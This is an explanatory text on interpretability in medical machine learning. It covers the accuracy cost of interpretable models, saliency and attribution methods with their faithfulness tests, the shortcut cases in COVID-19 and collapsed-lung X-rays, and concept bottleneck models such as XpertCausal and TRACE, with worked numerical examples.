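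*Stop comparing spells* defends mathematical interpretability in medicine but presents the opposing case fairly. In its example, one model predicts cardiac arrest from five understandable measurements and catches 75% of cases, while another combines hundreds of variables in ways that are hard to follow and catches 85%. Rejecting the second model on principle could lead to avoidable deaths. The paper responds that such gaps often arise because little effort went into the interpretable model. This is a claim about how research money has been spent, and testing it would require making that effort. The example also leaves out false alarms. A model can catch more arrests by raising more alarms, so the comparison is fair only if both models raise the same number of false alarms.

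The main reply to Rudin is that images and notes don't meet her condition of having meaningful features, because raw pixels and single words are not meaningful and the fields people code by hand leave much out. Rudin does list computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace black boxes, but those models are not short formulas.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, distinguishes strong from moderate interpretability by design. In the strong kind, the whole model is simple, such as a logistic regression or a small decision tree. In the moderate kind, a deep network handles part of the task and a more readable component handles the rest. Grote thinks that the strong kind is unlikely to match a state-of-the-art network on tasks like image diagnosis, and that the moderate kind has much better prospects. The moderate kind includes networks that name clinical findings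 before making a diagnosis and models that turn a note into answers to fixed questions. How much accuracy these models lose has to be measured case by case.

One of Grote's examples is BagNet, a network that processes small patches of an image separately and combines their evidence in a weighted sum. It came close to the best networks of its time on ImageNet, a large test with everyday photographs. A person can see exactly how much each patch contributed to the prediction, but not why the network gave the patch that score. The network also doesn't account for how distant patches relate to one another, which might matter for a finding such as an enlarged heart.

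Grote's main case is a network for mammograms that compares the edges of a lump with typical edges it has learned. Its AUROC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that its developers' results don't show how it compares with an unconstrained network, so the study does not give a value for $\Delta$.

Grote adds that some of the highest scores come from models that fit the quirks of a benchmark, and that a constrained model may score lower on the benchmark but be steadier in other hospitals. He grants that this is an empirical argument, which a better black box could refute. If a real gap remained, he would still prefer a model whose behaviour is known and stable to one that does very well in some conditions and goes badly wrong in others. As he says, that preference is a value judgement. It means misdiagnosing some patients whom the more accurate model would have diagnosed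 correctly, which is justified only if tests at other hospitals show that the chosen model is steadier.

### Weak baselines and hidden subgroups

Published gaps probably overstate the accuracy lost to interpretability more often than they understate it. Researchers usually write a paper to present a new, complex model, and have less reason to work on the simple one it is supposed to beat. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) cites a 2020 review which found that many published prediction models had not been compared with a well-tuned classical method. Hu similarly criticises the 2019 review, in which more than half of the studies did not clearly report how they had tuned their models.

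In *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data*, the accuracy lost by using a readable model depends heavily on which readable model is chosen. With structured data, a random forest reached 0.907 in predicting death within 30 days. A regression reached 0.724, a loss of 0.183, while naive Bayes reached 0.869 on the same patients, a loss of only 0.038. Naive Bayes is nearly as simple as regression and adds up the evidence from each variable as if the variables were independent. The random forest later reached 0.940 with notes, but it gained a set of clinical severity scores at the same time, so the study doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

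A small average gap between two models can also hide a large gap in one group of patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a disease, 100 of them from a minority group. A black box detects 80% of cases in both groups, or 800 in total. A simple score detects 81% of the majority's 900 cases and 50% of the minority's 100, or 779 in total. The simple score's detection rate is only about two percentage points lower overall, which looks like a fair exchange for readability, but it is 30 points lower for the minority. The black box could equally be the model that fails the smaller group, since a flexible model has more ways to fit the majority's patterns.

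Differences between patient groups are common enough to matter in practice. Lu and colleagues cite a diabetes model whose AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 in a demographically distinct part of the same national dataset. The cardiovascular study broke its London results down by ethnicity and deprivation. This was useful because over 93% of the patients in its development data were White, against about 65% in the London practices. Among men, the model ranked South Asian patients by risk least accurately. Among women, the clearest drop was for Black patients, and accuracy also tended to fall as deprivation increased. The breakdown covers only the hybrid model, not QRISK3, so it can't show whether a readable score would have served these patients better or worse.

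## Heatmaps and highlighted words: explaining a network after training

A hospital that chooses a black-box model for its accuracy can still add a post-hoc explanation to each prediction. The explanation is usually a heatmap (or saliency map) for images and a set of highlighted words for notes. Grad-CAM, a heatmap method from 2017, is the most widely used in practice. Of the 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 described an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

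All of these methods score the parts of an input, such as pixels, words or laboratory values, by their influence on the network's output. They measure influence differently, so their scores for the same prediction can differ.

### Gradients

The simplest method reuses the arithmetic of training, but for pixels instead of weights. An input gradient is how the network's score $S$, the log odds before the final conversion to a probability, changes with each pixel $x_i$:

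$$E_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

A large value means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the score. But a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the score equals a patch's brightness up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything brighter. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, even though blacking out the patch would drop the score to 0. Researchers call this saturation.

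Integrated gradients gets around saturation by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$ to the real one:

$$IG_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives 1, the whole change in the score. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

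The values depend on which baseline the user chooses. With a black image as the baseline, a pixel that is already black gets a value of zero no matter how the network used it, because $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero. This is a problem for X-rays, where the air around a collapsed lung is dark. A variant called expected gradients reduces the problem by averaging over many real images as baselines.

### Grad-CAM on a film with four quarters

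Grad-CAM works on the last feature maps of a convolutional network instead of on the pixels. It averages the gradient of the score over all $Z$ cells of each map $A_k$ to get one weight per map. Then it adds up the maps with those weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(u)}, \qquad L(u) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u)\Big)$$

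Suppose a tiny network's last layer has two maps, each with four cells, and each cell covers one quarter of the film. The network averages each map to get $h_1$ and $h_2$ and computes $S = 2h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$.

| Quarter of the film | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Lower left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |

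Both averages are 1, so the score is 1.5 and the predicted risk is 82%. Each cell makes up a quarter of its map's average, so the weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and −1/4 = −0.25. The upper right quarter gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.75, and it is the only quarter the heatmap colours. The heatmap does not show that the lower left quarter counted against disease.

The weighted sums add up to 1, which is the score minus the constant 0.5. The same identity holds for any network that ends by averaging its maps and taking a weighted sum. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map in such a network rearranges the evidence already in the score, so it is not an independent check on the score. The map is also coarse. Their convolutional network reduces a film of 320 × 320 pixels to a grid of 10 × 10 cells, so each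 cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

### Covering parts of the input

Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the score changes, so it needs no gradients. If covering the upper right quarter of the toy film sets both maps to 0 there, the score falls to −0.25 and the risk falls from 82% to 44%. Covering the lower left quarter raises the risk to 88%. On real images, the covering can disturb the network. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, blurred a 12.5 mm window of each mammogram instead of blacking it out, and moved the window in steps of 6 mm.

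Covering one region at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If a film shows two nodules and either is enough for a high score, covering either one changes little, so both look unimportant. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) therefore covers random combinations of regions and fits a small linear regression to the resulting scores, giving more weight to versions close to the original. It uses the regression coefficients as the explanation. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each film.

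SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The value for feature $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|F|-|T|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features and $f(T)$ is the prediction when the model has only the features in $T$. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% with no findings, 20% with fever alone, 10% with cough alone and 50% with both. Fever adds 10 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added after cough, so its value is the average, 25. Cough adds 0 points if it is added first and 30 after fever, so its value is 15. The two values sum to 40 points, the difference between 10% and 50%. With 20 features there are over a million subsets, so in practice software estimates the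 values from a sample.

### Attention as highlighted words

Transformers already compute attention shares when they make a prediction, so displaying them takes almost no extra computation. In the earlier example, the token "pain" gave 67% of its attention to "no". That share measures only how much of the value list for "no" went into the mixture for "pain" in one layer, so it does not necessarily show how important "no" was to the prediction. If the list contains small numbers, even a large share adds little, and later layers mix everything again. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that raw attention is also not tied to any particular answer, so it gives the same map for "why malignant?" and "why benign?". Newer methods combine the shares across layers, and some also weight them by the gradient of the chosen answer.

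### Counterfactual images

A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered to the prediction. In the toy film this was the upper right quarter, but the map would look the same whether the network had responded there to a nodule, a rib or a letter stamped on the film. None of the methods above shows what the network detected in a region, or whether it was a good reason for the prediction.

Counterfactual images come closer to the "what". They show the patient's image with the smallest change that would flip the prediction:

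$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the predicted class and $d$ measures how much the image has changed. But the smallest change in pixels need not correspond to a medical change. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, explains that methods that minimise the change, or paste in a tile from another patient's scan, tend to produce images that no patient could have.

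Many researchers therefore use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network alters images while another learns to tell the altered images from real ones. In a common version, one network makes healthy films look diseased and another turns them back, with a penalty if the result differs from the original. This discourages changes unrelated to the disease. But the GAN learns what distinguishes two collections of images, which may differ from what the classifier uses, so researchers still have to run the altered image through the classifier to see whether its prediction flips.

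### Does the map depend on the network?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a basic test of faithfulness. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both cases.

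Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the layers, gave nearly the same picture after the weights were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Integrated gradients fell in between. Randomising the weights scrambled the signs of its values, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible, and a person could easily have accepted the picture as an explanation.

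*Sanity Checks* was very influential, but its findings about particular methods are less certain than they first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Passing is also weak evidence, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

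A map can highlight the right part of an image even when the network cannot diagnose the disease. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) built a lung-nodule network with gates that shut off some patches of a CT image, and proved that, for a given gate pattern, the shut patches cannot affect the prediction. When they retrained the network with shuffled diagnoses, its AUROC for malignancy was 0.48, no better than guessing. Yet its gate maps correlated with the original network's at 0.993, about the same as the correlation between two properly trained versions (0.992), and they located the nodule just as well. The gates had learned the location from radiologists' outlines, which the researchers supplied for half of the training patients and did not shuffle.

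### Removing what the map marks

A deletion test removes, in batches, the regions that a map ranks highest and tracks how fast the network's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so confidence should rise quickly if the map is accurate. Both tests check the map against the network's behavior rather than a doctor's opinion, but the results depend on what replaces the removed regions.

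Poolpol and colleagues found that heatmap scores for a breast MRI transformer depended on how they removed image patches. They scored each map by the area under the network's confidence curve as patches were removed, where lower is better. When they replaced patches with black, random order scored 0.355 and the best heatmap method scored 0.346, so the maps looked almost useless. When they made the transformer skip the patches instead, random order scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted form of attention both scored 0.336. This is probably because scans with black squares are unlike the training data, so the network's confidence drops whichever patches are blacked out. Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement, but Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention stayed ahead of the rest throughout, and changes in the order of those two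 were within the margin of error.

But Grad-CAM isn't a safe choice for every network. On a small convolutional network for lung nodules, Parveen and Zia found it about as good as random order (0.700 against 0.683 on their scale, where higher is better). It had scored worse than random in their first attempt because of two flaws in their code. Anyone relying on a heatmap needs to test the method on the same network, with the software that will produce the maps.

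For text, the corresponding argument began in 2019 with "Attention is not Explanation" by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace. They found that attention shares often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and that they could often find very different shares that gave nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in "Attention is not not Explanation" that a network learns its attention together with its other weights, so swapping in new shares for one sentence doesn't show that another trained network would use them. When they trained whole networks to have different attention, the alternative shares were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model.

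*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods for explaining networks that predict death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes from diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time. The test removed the features that each method ranked as important, then those it ranked as irrelevant, and measured how much the prediction changed. Attention weighted by gradients did best. Across six pairings of an attention-based network with a task, it beat random highlighting in all six and integrated gradients in four. It also ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

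LIME did worse than random highlighting in three of nine combinations, though it used only 200 altered copies per patient, which is a small sample. SHAP always beat random highlighting, but running it on all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would have taken an estimated 300 hours. Fan and colleagues suggest adding an attention layer to older networks to make them easier to explain. They report no harm to accuracy, although AUROC fell by 0.014 for predicting death and 0.016 for the diabetes complication, a small loss like those discussed in the previous section. They also caution that the findings may not apply to scans or free-text notes.

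### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Many studies check heatmaps against an expert's outline of the finding. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues found that seven heatmap methods located findings less accurately than radiologists did. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and it located findings better when the model was more confident.

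Chapagai and colleagues tested newer networks on the same benchmark. On 520 findings, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The maps located large, central findings well. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network's map hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time, but in Vietnam it hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time.

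A heatmap can miss a tumour because the map is wrong or because the network isn't using the tumour. Jaheen partly separated these causes. In 1,345 mammogram views with cancer, the Grad-CAM peak hit 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in others. About half of that gap came from the mix of cases, mainly because more cancers in dense breasts appear as clusters of calcium specks, which the maps locate poorly. Jaheen then filled in each tumour with surrounding tissue and measured how far the malignancy score fell. The score fell less in dense breasts, so the classifiers were relying less on the tumour there. Some of the maps that missed the tumour may therefore have correctly shown what the network was using.

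One heatmap method can agree best with experts while another is most faithful to the network. For cancer in lymph nodes, *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* found that a variant of Grad-CAM agreed best with pathologists' outlines, while a version of SHAP was the most faithful to the model. Clinicians' ratings of heatmaps measure only agreement with experts. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of Grad-CAM maps from a chest X-ray network at an average of 4.39 out of 5, but they reviewed only cases the network had classified correctly.

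### How heatmaps helped to expose the COVID-19 shortcut

Within months of the start of the pandemic, many groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with near-perfect accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a network using the earlier groups' methods. The 112,120 films without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and the 408 with COVID-19 came from a public collection of images, many of them cropped from journal articles. Any difference between the two sources, medical or not, would therefore distinguish films with COVID-19 from those without. The researchers also assembled a seemingly fairer dataset from a single region of Spain.

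The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUROC was above 0.99 on new films from the same sources, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Performance fell just as much for simpler models, including a logistic regression on a network's learned features, and for networks trained after the researchers tightened the definition of a positive film. Much of the performance depended on something specific to the sources, but the scores couldn't show what it was.

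The heatmaps, made with expected gradients, suggested features that the classifier might be using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the film, the diaphragm, arrows left over from journal figures, and side markers, the letters showing the patient's left or right. A GAN trained to turn negative films into positive ones and back changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders of the image. The classifier reliably gave the altered films the opposite label, so the GAN had found features that the classifier used.

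DeGrave and colleagues then tested the candidates directly. They swapped the side markers between a positive film and a negative one, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers raised the negative film's log odds from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the predicted risk from about one in a million to 50%. It lowered the positive film's log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, but the predicted risk stayed near 99%. In another negative film, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive films. The log odds rose from −11.24 to −4.77, but the predicted risk stayed below 1%. The markers and the patient's position therefore had large effects on the model's output, but neither determined every prediction alone.

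The study also suggests that testing on outside patients may not expose every shortcut. Separate networks identified a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest with AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher on outside films. If COVID-19 were more common in the same sex among both the training and outside patients, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

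The maps were useful here because the shortcuts lay in odd places and the researchers tested each suspicion with an experiment. Clinicians who reviewed the PulmoX-Net maps also found attention to artifacts in 9% of them, even though every prediction was correct.

### A reassuring map over a wrong reason

Some shortcuts lie in the same place as the disease, so a heatmap may not reveal them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, so a drain in an old film is a strong sign that the diagnosis had already been made. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that networks trained to detect collapsed lungs did worse when the test left out films with drains. An alert would be most useful for patients without drains. A drain sits in the same space as the escaped air, and a Grad-CAM cell 32 pixels wide could easily cover both. A radiologist would see colour over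 the correct part of the chest and have no reason to object. The problem may be worse in discharge notes, where a highlighted phrase can make medical sense and still be a by-product of the diagnosis.

Chapagai and colleagues measured how often a plausible heatmap accompanies a wrong answer. They trained networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. For each flag, they divided the share of the heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered, so an evenly spread map would score 1. The convolutional network's maps had median scores between 1.55 and 1.67, whether the flag was right or wrong. A false alarm, like a correct flag, comes from strong evidence somewhere in the chest.

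Using this score to separate correct flags from false alarms gave an AUROC of 0.484 at the original hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three, with 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding the heatmap score to a detector based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than about 0.01. It lowered the AUROC in Hanoi, because concentrated maps were right more often there but had been wrong slightly more often at the original hospital. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi flags cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the best-placed heat cut it only to 50%.

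Some of the false alarms at the original hospital may have been real findings that the labels missed, since software had extracted those labels from written reports. The measure also records only whether the heat lies on the chest, and a radiologist looking at the maps might have caught details that it missed, but none did so. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, found that heatmaps often improve clinicians' opinion of a system but have a less clear effect on their decisions.

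## Image models that name clinical findings first

A heatmap shows where in an image a network responded, but not what it responded to. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named clinical findings, then uses only those findings to make its final prediction. A radiologist gets the diagnosis along with a list of findings, such as "fluid around the lung 90%, enlarged heart 15%", and can disagree with any of them.

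Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name. Similar models had existed since about 2009, but ordinary networks had soon overtaken them in accuracy. The model consists of two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The function $g$ is usually a convolutional network that turns the image $x$ into one score per finding, and $f$ turns those scores into the prediction. Since $f$ never receives the image, the image can affect the prediction only through the scores. When $f$ is a logistic regression, it has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary image network, except that each input is the score for a named finding.

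Koh and colleagues converted an ordinary network by giving one layer as many units as there were findings and adding a loss that pushed each unit towards the value a person had recorded for its finding. People have to record these values for the training images, but not for new patients' images.

### Three ways to train the two functions

Write $L_Y$ for the error in the final prediction and $L_C$ for the error in one finding. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

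- **Independent.** $g$ learns to predict the findings from the images, and $f$ learns to predict the outcome from the true findings. The two meet only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential.** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the findings that $g$ predicts, so it can adapt to $g$'s typical mistakes.
- **Joint.** Both learn at once, by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error:

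$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the recorded value of finding $j$ for patient $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the findings get in training. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the findings. A very large $\lambda$ gives much the same result as sequential training.

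In the medical test, models predicted a four-level grade of osteoarthritis from a set of 36,369 knee X-rays. The bottleneck models first predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then predicted the grade from them. The root mean square error in the grade was 0.418 with sequential or joint training, 0.435 with independent training and 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues also tried to predict the findings from the ordinary network's internal values with a linear formula. The error per finding was 0.68, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models, so the ordinary network had not learned the findings in an easily readable form.

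Knee arthritis is a favourable case, because radiologists grade it by looking at these same findings. Naming attributes first reduced accuracy on the other task, which was to identify 200 species of birds from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for the other two schemes.

### What happens when a clinician corrects a finding

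Suppose that $f$ computes the log odds of severe arthritis as −3 + 2.5 × narrowing + 1.5 × bone spur, and that $g$ scores an X-ray 0.9 for narrowing and 0.8 for a bone spur. The sum is 0.45 and the predicted risk is 61%. If a radiologist decides that the supposed spur is an artifact and sets its score to 0, the sum drops to −0.75 and the risk to 32%. This kind of correction is called an intervention and requires no retraining. When Koh and colleagues simulated a person who corrected some of the findings, the models became substantially more accurate than an ordinary network.

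An intervention changes the model's score for a finding, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score may improve the prediction, but it doesn't show whether reducing the swelling would help the knee. Users can also correct findings when nobody can follow how $f$ turns them into a prediction. In the knee model, $f$ was a small three-layer neural network, so a radiologist could see how a correction changed the prediction but not why.

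The intermediate step can also be a map of the tissue instead of a list of findings. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) described a system from Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google's DeepMind that read three-dimensional scans of the retina. One network labelled the scan by tissue type, and another made the diagnosis from that map alone. According to the editorial *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, the system covered more than 50 conditions, graded the urgency of referral on four levels, and matched or exceeded clinical experts. Using two networks also made it much quicker to adapt the system to another make of scanner. Tissue looks different in the new scanner's images, but the correct map stays the same, so only the first network needs much retraining.

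### XpertCausal: from diseases to findings and back

Most concept bottleneck models compute the disease directly from the findings. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) instead starts from the diseases, because diseases cause findings. Its model, XpertCausal, has 11 findings and 6 diagnostic labels, one of which is "no relevant finding". A radiologist marked each of the 66 pairs of finding and diagnosis as a strong link, a weak link or no link. The model can use only the 21 pairs that have a link.

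The probability that a finding appears comes from a formula called noisy-OR, which medical programs already used around 1990:

$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1 - b_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j = 1}(1 - s_{jk})$$

The strength $s_{jk}$ is the chance that disease $j$ produces finding $k$. The leak $b_k$ is the chance that the finding appears without any of the listed diseases. The formula multiplies the chances that each cause fails to produce the finding, then subtracts the product from 1. If the leak is 0.05 and the patient has one disease of strength 0.6, the finding appears with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.62. A second disease of strength 0.3 raises the probability to 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.73.

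To make a diagnosis, the model uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from findings to diseases. Suppose 10% of patients have the first disease, and the other diseases are ignored. The finding then appears in 62% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. Among patients who have the finding, the share with the disease is 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.045), or 58%. XpertCausal does the same for all findings and every combination of diseases at once, which is feasible because six labels allow at most 64 combinations. Training adjusts the strengths, starting from the radiologist's markings.

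Rafferty and colleagues used 40,083 chest X-rays and kept a tenth of them for testing. They compared XpertCausal with an ordinary network and with two other models that received the same predicted findings. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, from image to diagnosis | 0.683 | 0.038 |
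| Findings, then a decision tree | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| Findings, then noisy-OR with links learned from data | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.008 |

Without the radiologist's markings, the third model learned its own links, including one in which a collapsed lung often produces the finding "unremarkable", with a strength of 0.46. No radiologist would accept that link, and anyone who inspected the model could find it.

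### Why this does not make the bottleneck free

In the table, the AUROC is 0.11 higher when a network must predict through 11 findings. The cost of interpretability, $\Delta$, can't be negative in theory, so this gap points to a weak baseline. The ordinary network uses InceptionV3, the same design that detects the findings for the other three models. That design reached an average AUROC of 0.801 on the findings, so it could clearly extract a good deal of information from these films.

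The bottleneck models also had more to learn from, since each training film came with 11 findings as well as the diagnoses. A fairer baseline would be a network that learns to predict both the findings and the diagnoses without having to base the diagnoses on the findings. Koh and colleagues tested such a network. It had the lowest error of all on the birds (16.2%). On the knees its error was 0.425, lower than with the ordinary network or independent training but higher than with the other two schemes.

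The labels are a further problem because software extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same radiology report, by searching for phrases that a radiologist had listed. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia tends to mention the cloudy lung that made her suspect it, so the recorded findings partly restate the diagnosis. Some findings are nearly diagnoses themselves, such as "infection", which is strong evidence for pneumonia in XpertCausal, and "unremarkable", which is the only finding linked to "no relevant finding". Findings recorded by someone who didn't know the diagnosis might support it less well. Rafferty and colleagues also relied on one radiologist for the list of phrases and the links between findings and diagnoses, and did not test on films from another source.

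Parveen and Zia made a better-matched comparison. They trained three types of network on 764 lung nodules, once with a concept bottleneck of six features that radiologists had rated, such as spiculation and margin, and once without. They used the same images, patient splits and training settings both times.

| Type of network | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.063 |
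| Vision transformer | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.004 |
| Mamba (processes patches in sequence) | 0.869 | 0.843 | 0.026 |

The bottleneck barely reduced the transformer's accuracy, but the transformer was less accurate to begin with. Comparing the best model of each kind, as in the definition of $\Delta$, gives 0.908 without the bottleneck and 0.873 with it, a loss of about 0.035. Even this may be an underestimate, because the radiologists who rated the six features also rated whether each nodule was malignant, and their ratings were used as the labels without reference to a biopsy.

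Naming findings first can reduce performance only slightly. Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, attached a bottleneck of 34 findings to an existing model for ovarian ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic. On a set of 164 images, the AUROC was 0.916 with the bottleneck and 0.920 without it. On a separate, harder set of 644 images, the two versions were level. Accuracy at the chosen cut-off fell from 89% to 85% on the first set, a difference of about seven images.

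### Brain tumours: corrections that help and corrections that harm

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour, and doctors judge its response to treatment by comparing MRI scans under criteria called RANO. These count the disease as progressing if the tumour's volume grows by at least 40%, if a two-dimensional measure of its size grows by at least 25%, or if a new lesion appears. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) presents a concept bottleneck model based on these criteria. A network estimates the tumour's size on both scans, fixed arithmetic calculates the percentage changes and checks the thresholds, and a small learned network picks one of four outcomes, from complete response to progression. If a clinician corrects a volume, the arithmetic updates everything that depends on it.

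The data were 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients. The score was macro F1, which combines the share of an outcome's cases that the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that outcome, then averages over the four outcomes (1 is perfect). TRACE scored 0.477. Three published black-box models scored 0.500, 0.505 and 0.616 on the same collection, though with differences in evaluation. An older type of concept model scored 0.254.

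Tarek and colleagues then replaced the model's estimates with the true values, one to eight at a time. The average score was 0.576 when they corrected the most helpful values first and 0.392 when they corrected values at random, which is worse than making no corrections. A single correction can make a set of numbers inconsistent. Suppose the model estimates a tumour at 10 cm³ on both scans when the true volume is 20 cm³ on both. The tumour is stable, and the model's two errors cancel. If a clinician corrects only the later volume, the calculated growth is 100%, and the tumour is flagged as progressing.

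The 0.576 is also optimistic because the researchers used the true outcomes to work out which corrections helped most, and a clinician wouldn't know the best order. The "true" volumes came from software that had outlined the tumours automatically, and the model received these outlines as part of its input. A program could have calculated the volumes directly from the outlines, without a network to estimate them or a person to correct them.

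In one patient, though, the corrections worked as intended. The model initially predicted a complete response, but the disease was progressing. Correcting two volumes changed the thresholds, and the prediction changed to progression.

### Findings that are missing from the list

Even with every measurement correct, the RANO thresholds alone scored only 0.346 on the tumour scans. They identified none of the 26 complete responses and missed 41% of the progressions. Tarek and colleagues suggest that the doctors who assigned the labels also considered steroid treatment, the patient's general decline and disease that is hard to measure. The model includes none of these factors, so correcting its measurements cannot account for them.

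The effect of leaving findings off the list is hard to study on real patients, because nobody knows the complete list. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on known body parts. An ordinary network identified the type 88% of the time. A bottleneck model with the right list of parts scored 84.5%, and 92.0% after a perfect corrector had checked the parts it was unsure of. With a list that left out several foot shapes, as an annotator who had seen only some of the robots might write, the model scored 77.6%, and 85.7% with corrections, still below the ordinary network. Among robots with an unlisted foot shape, it was right 77% of the time even after every listed part had been corrected, compared with 92% for the others. A model using a list of findings drawn up from common presentations of a disease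 could fail on unusual ones in the same way.

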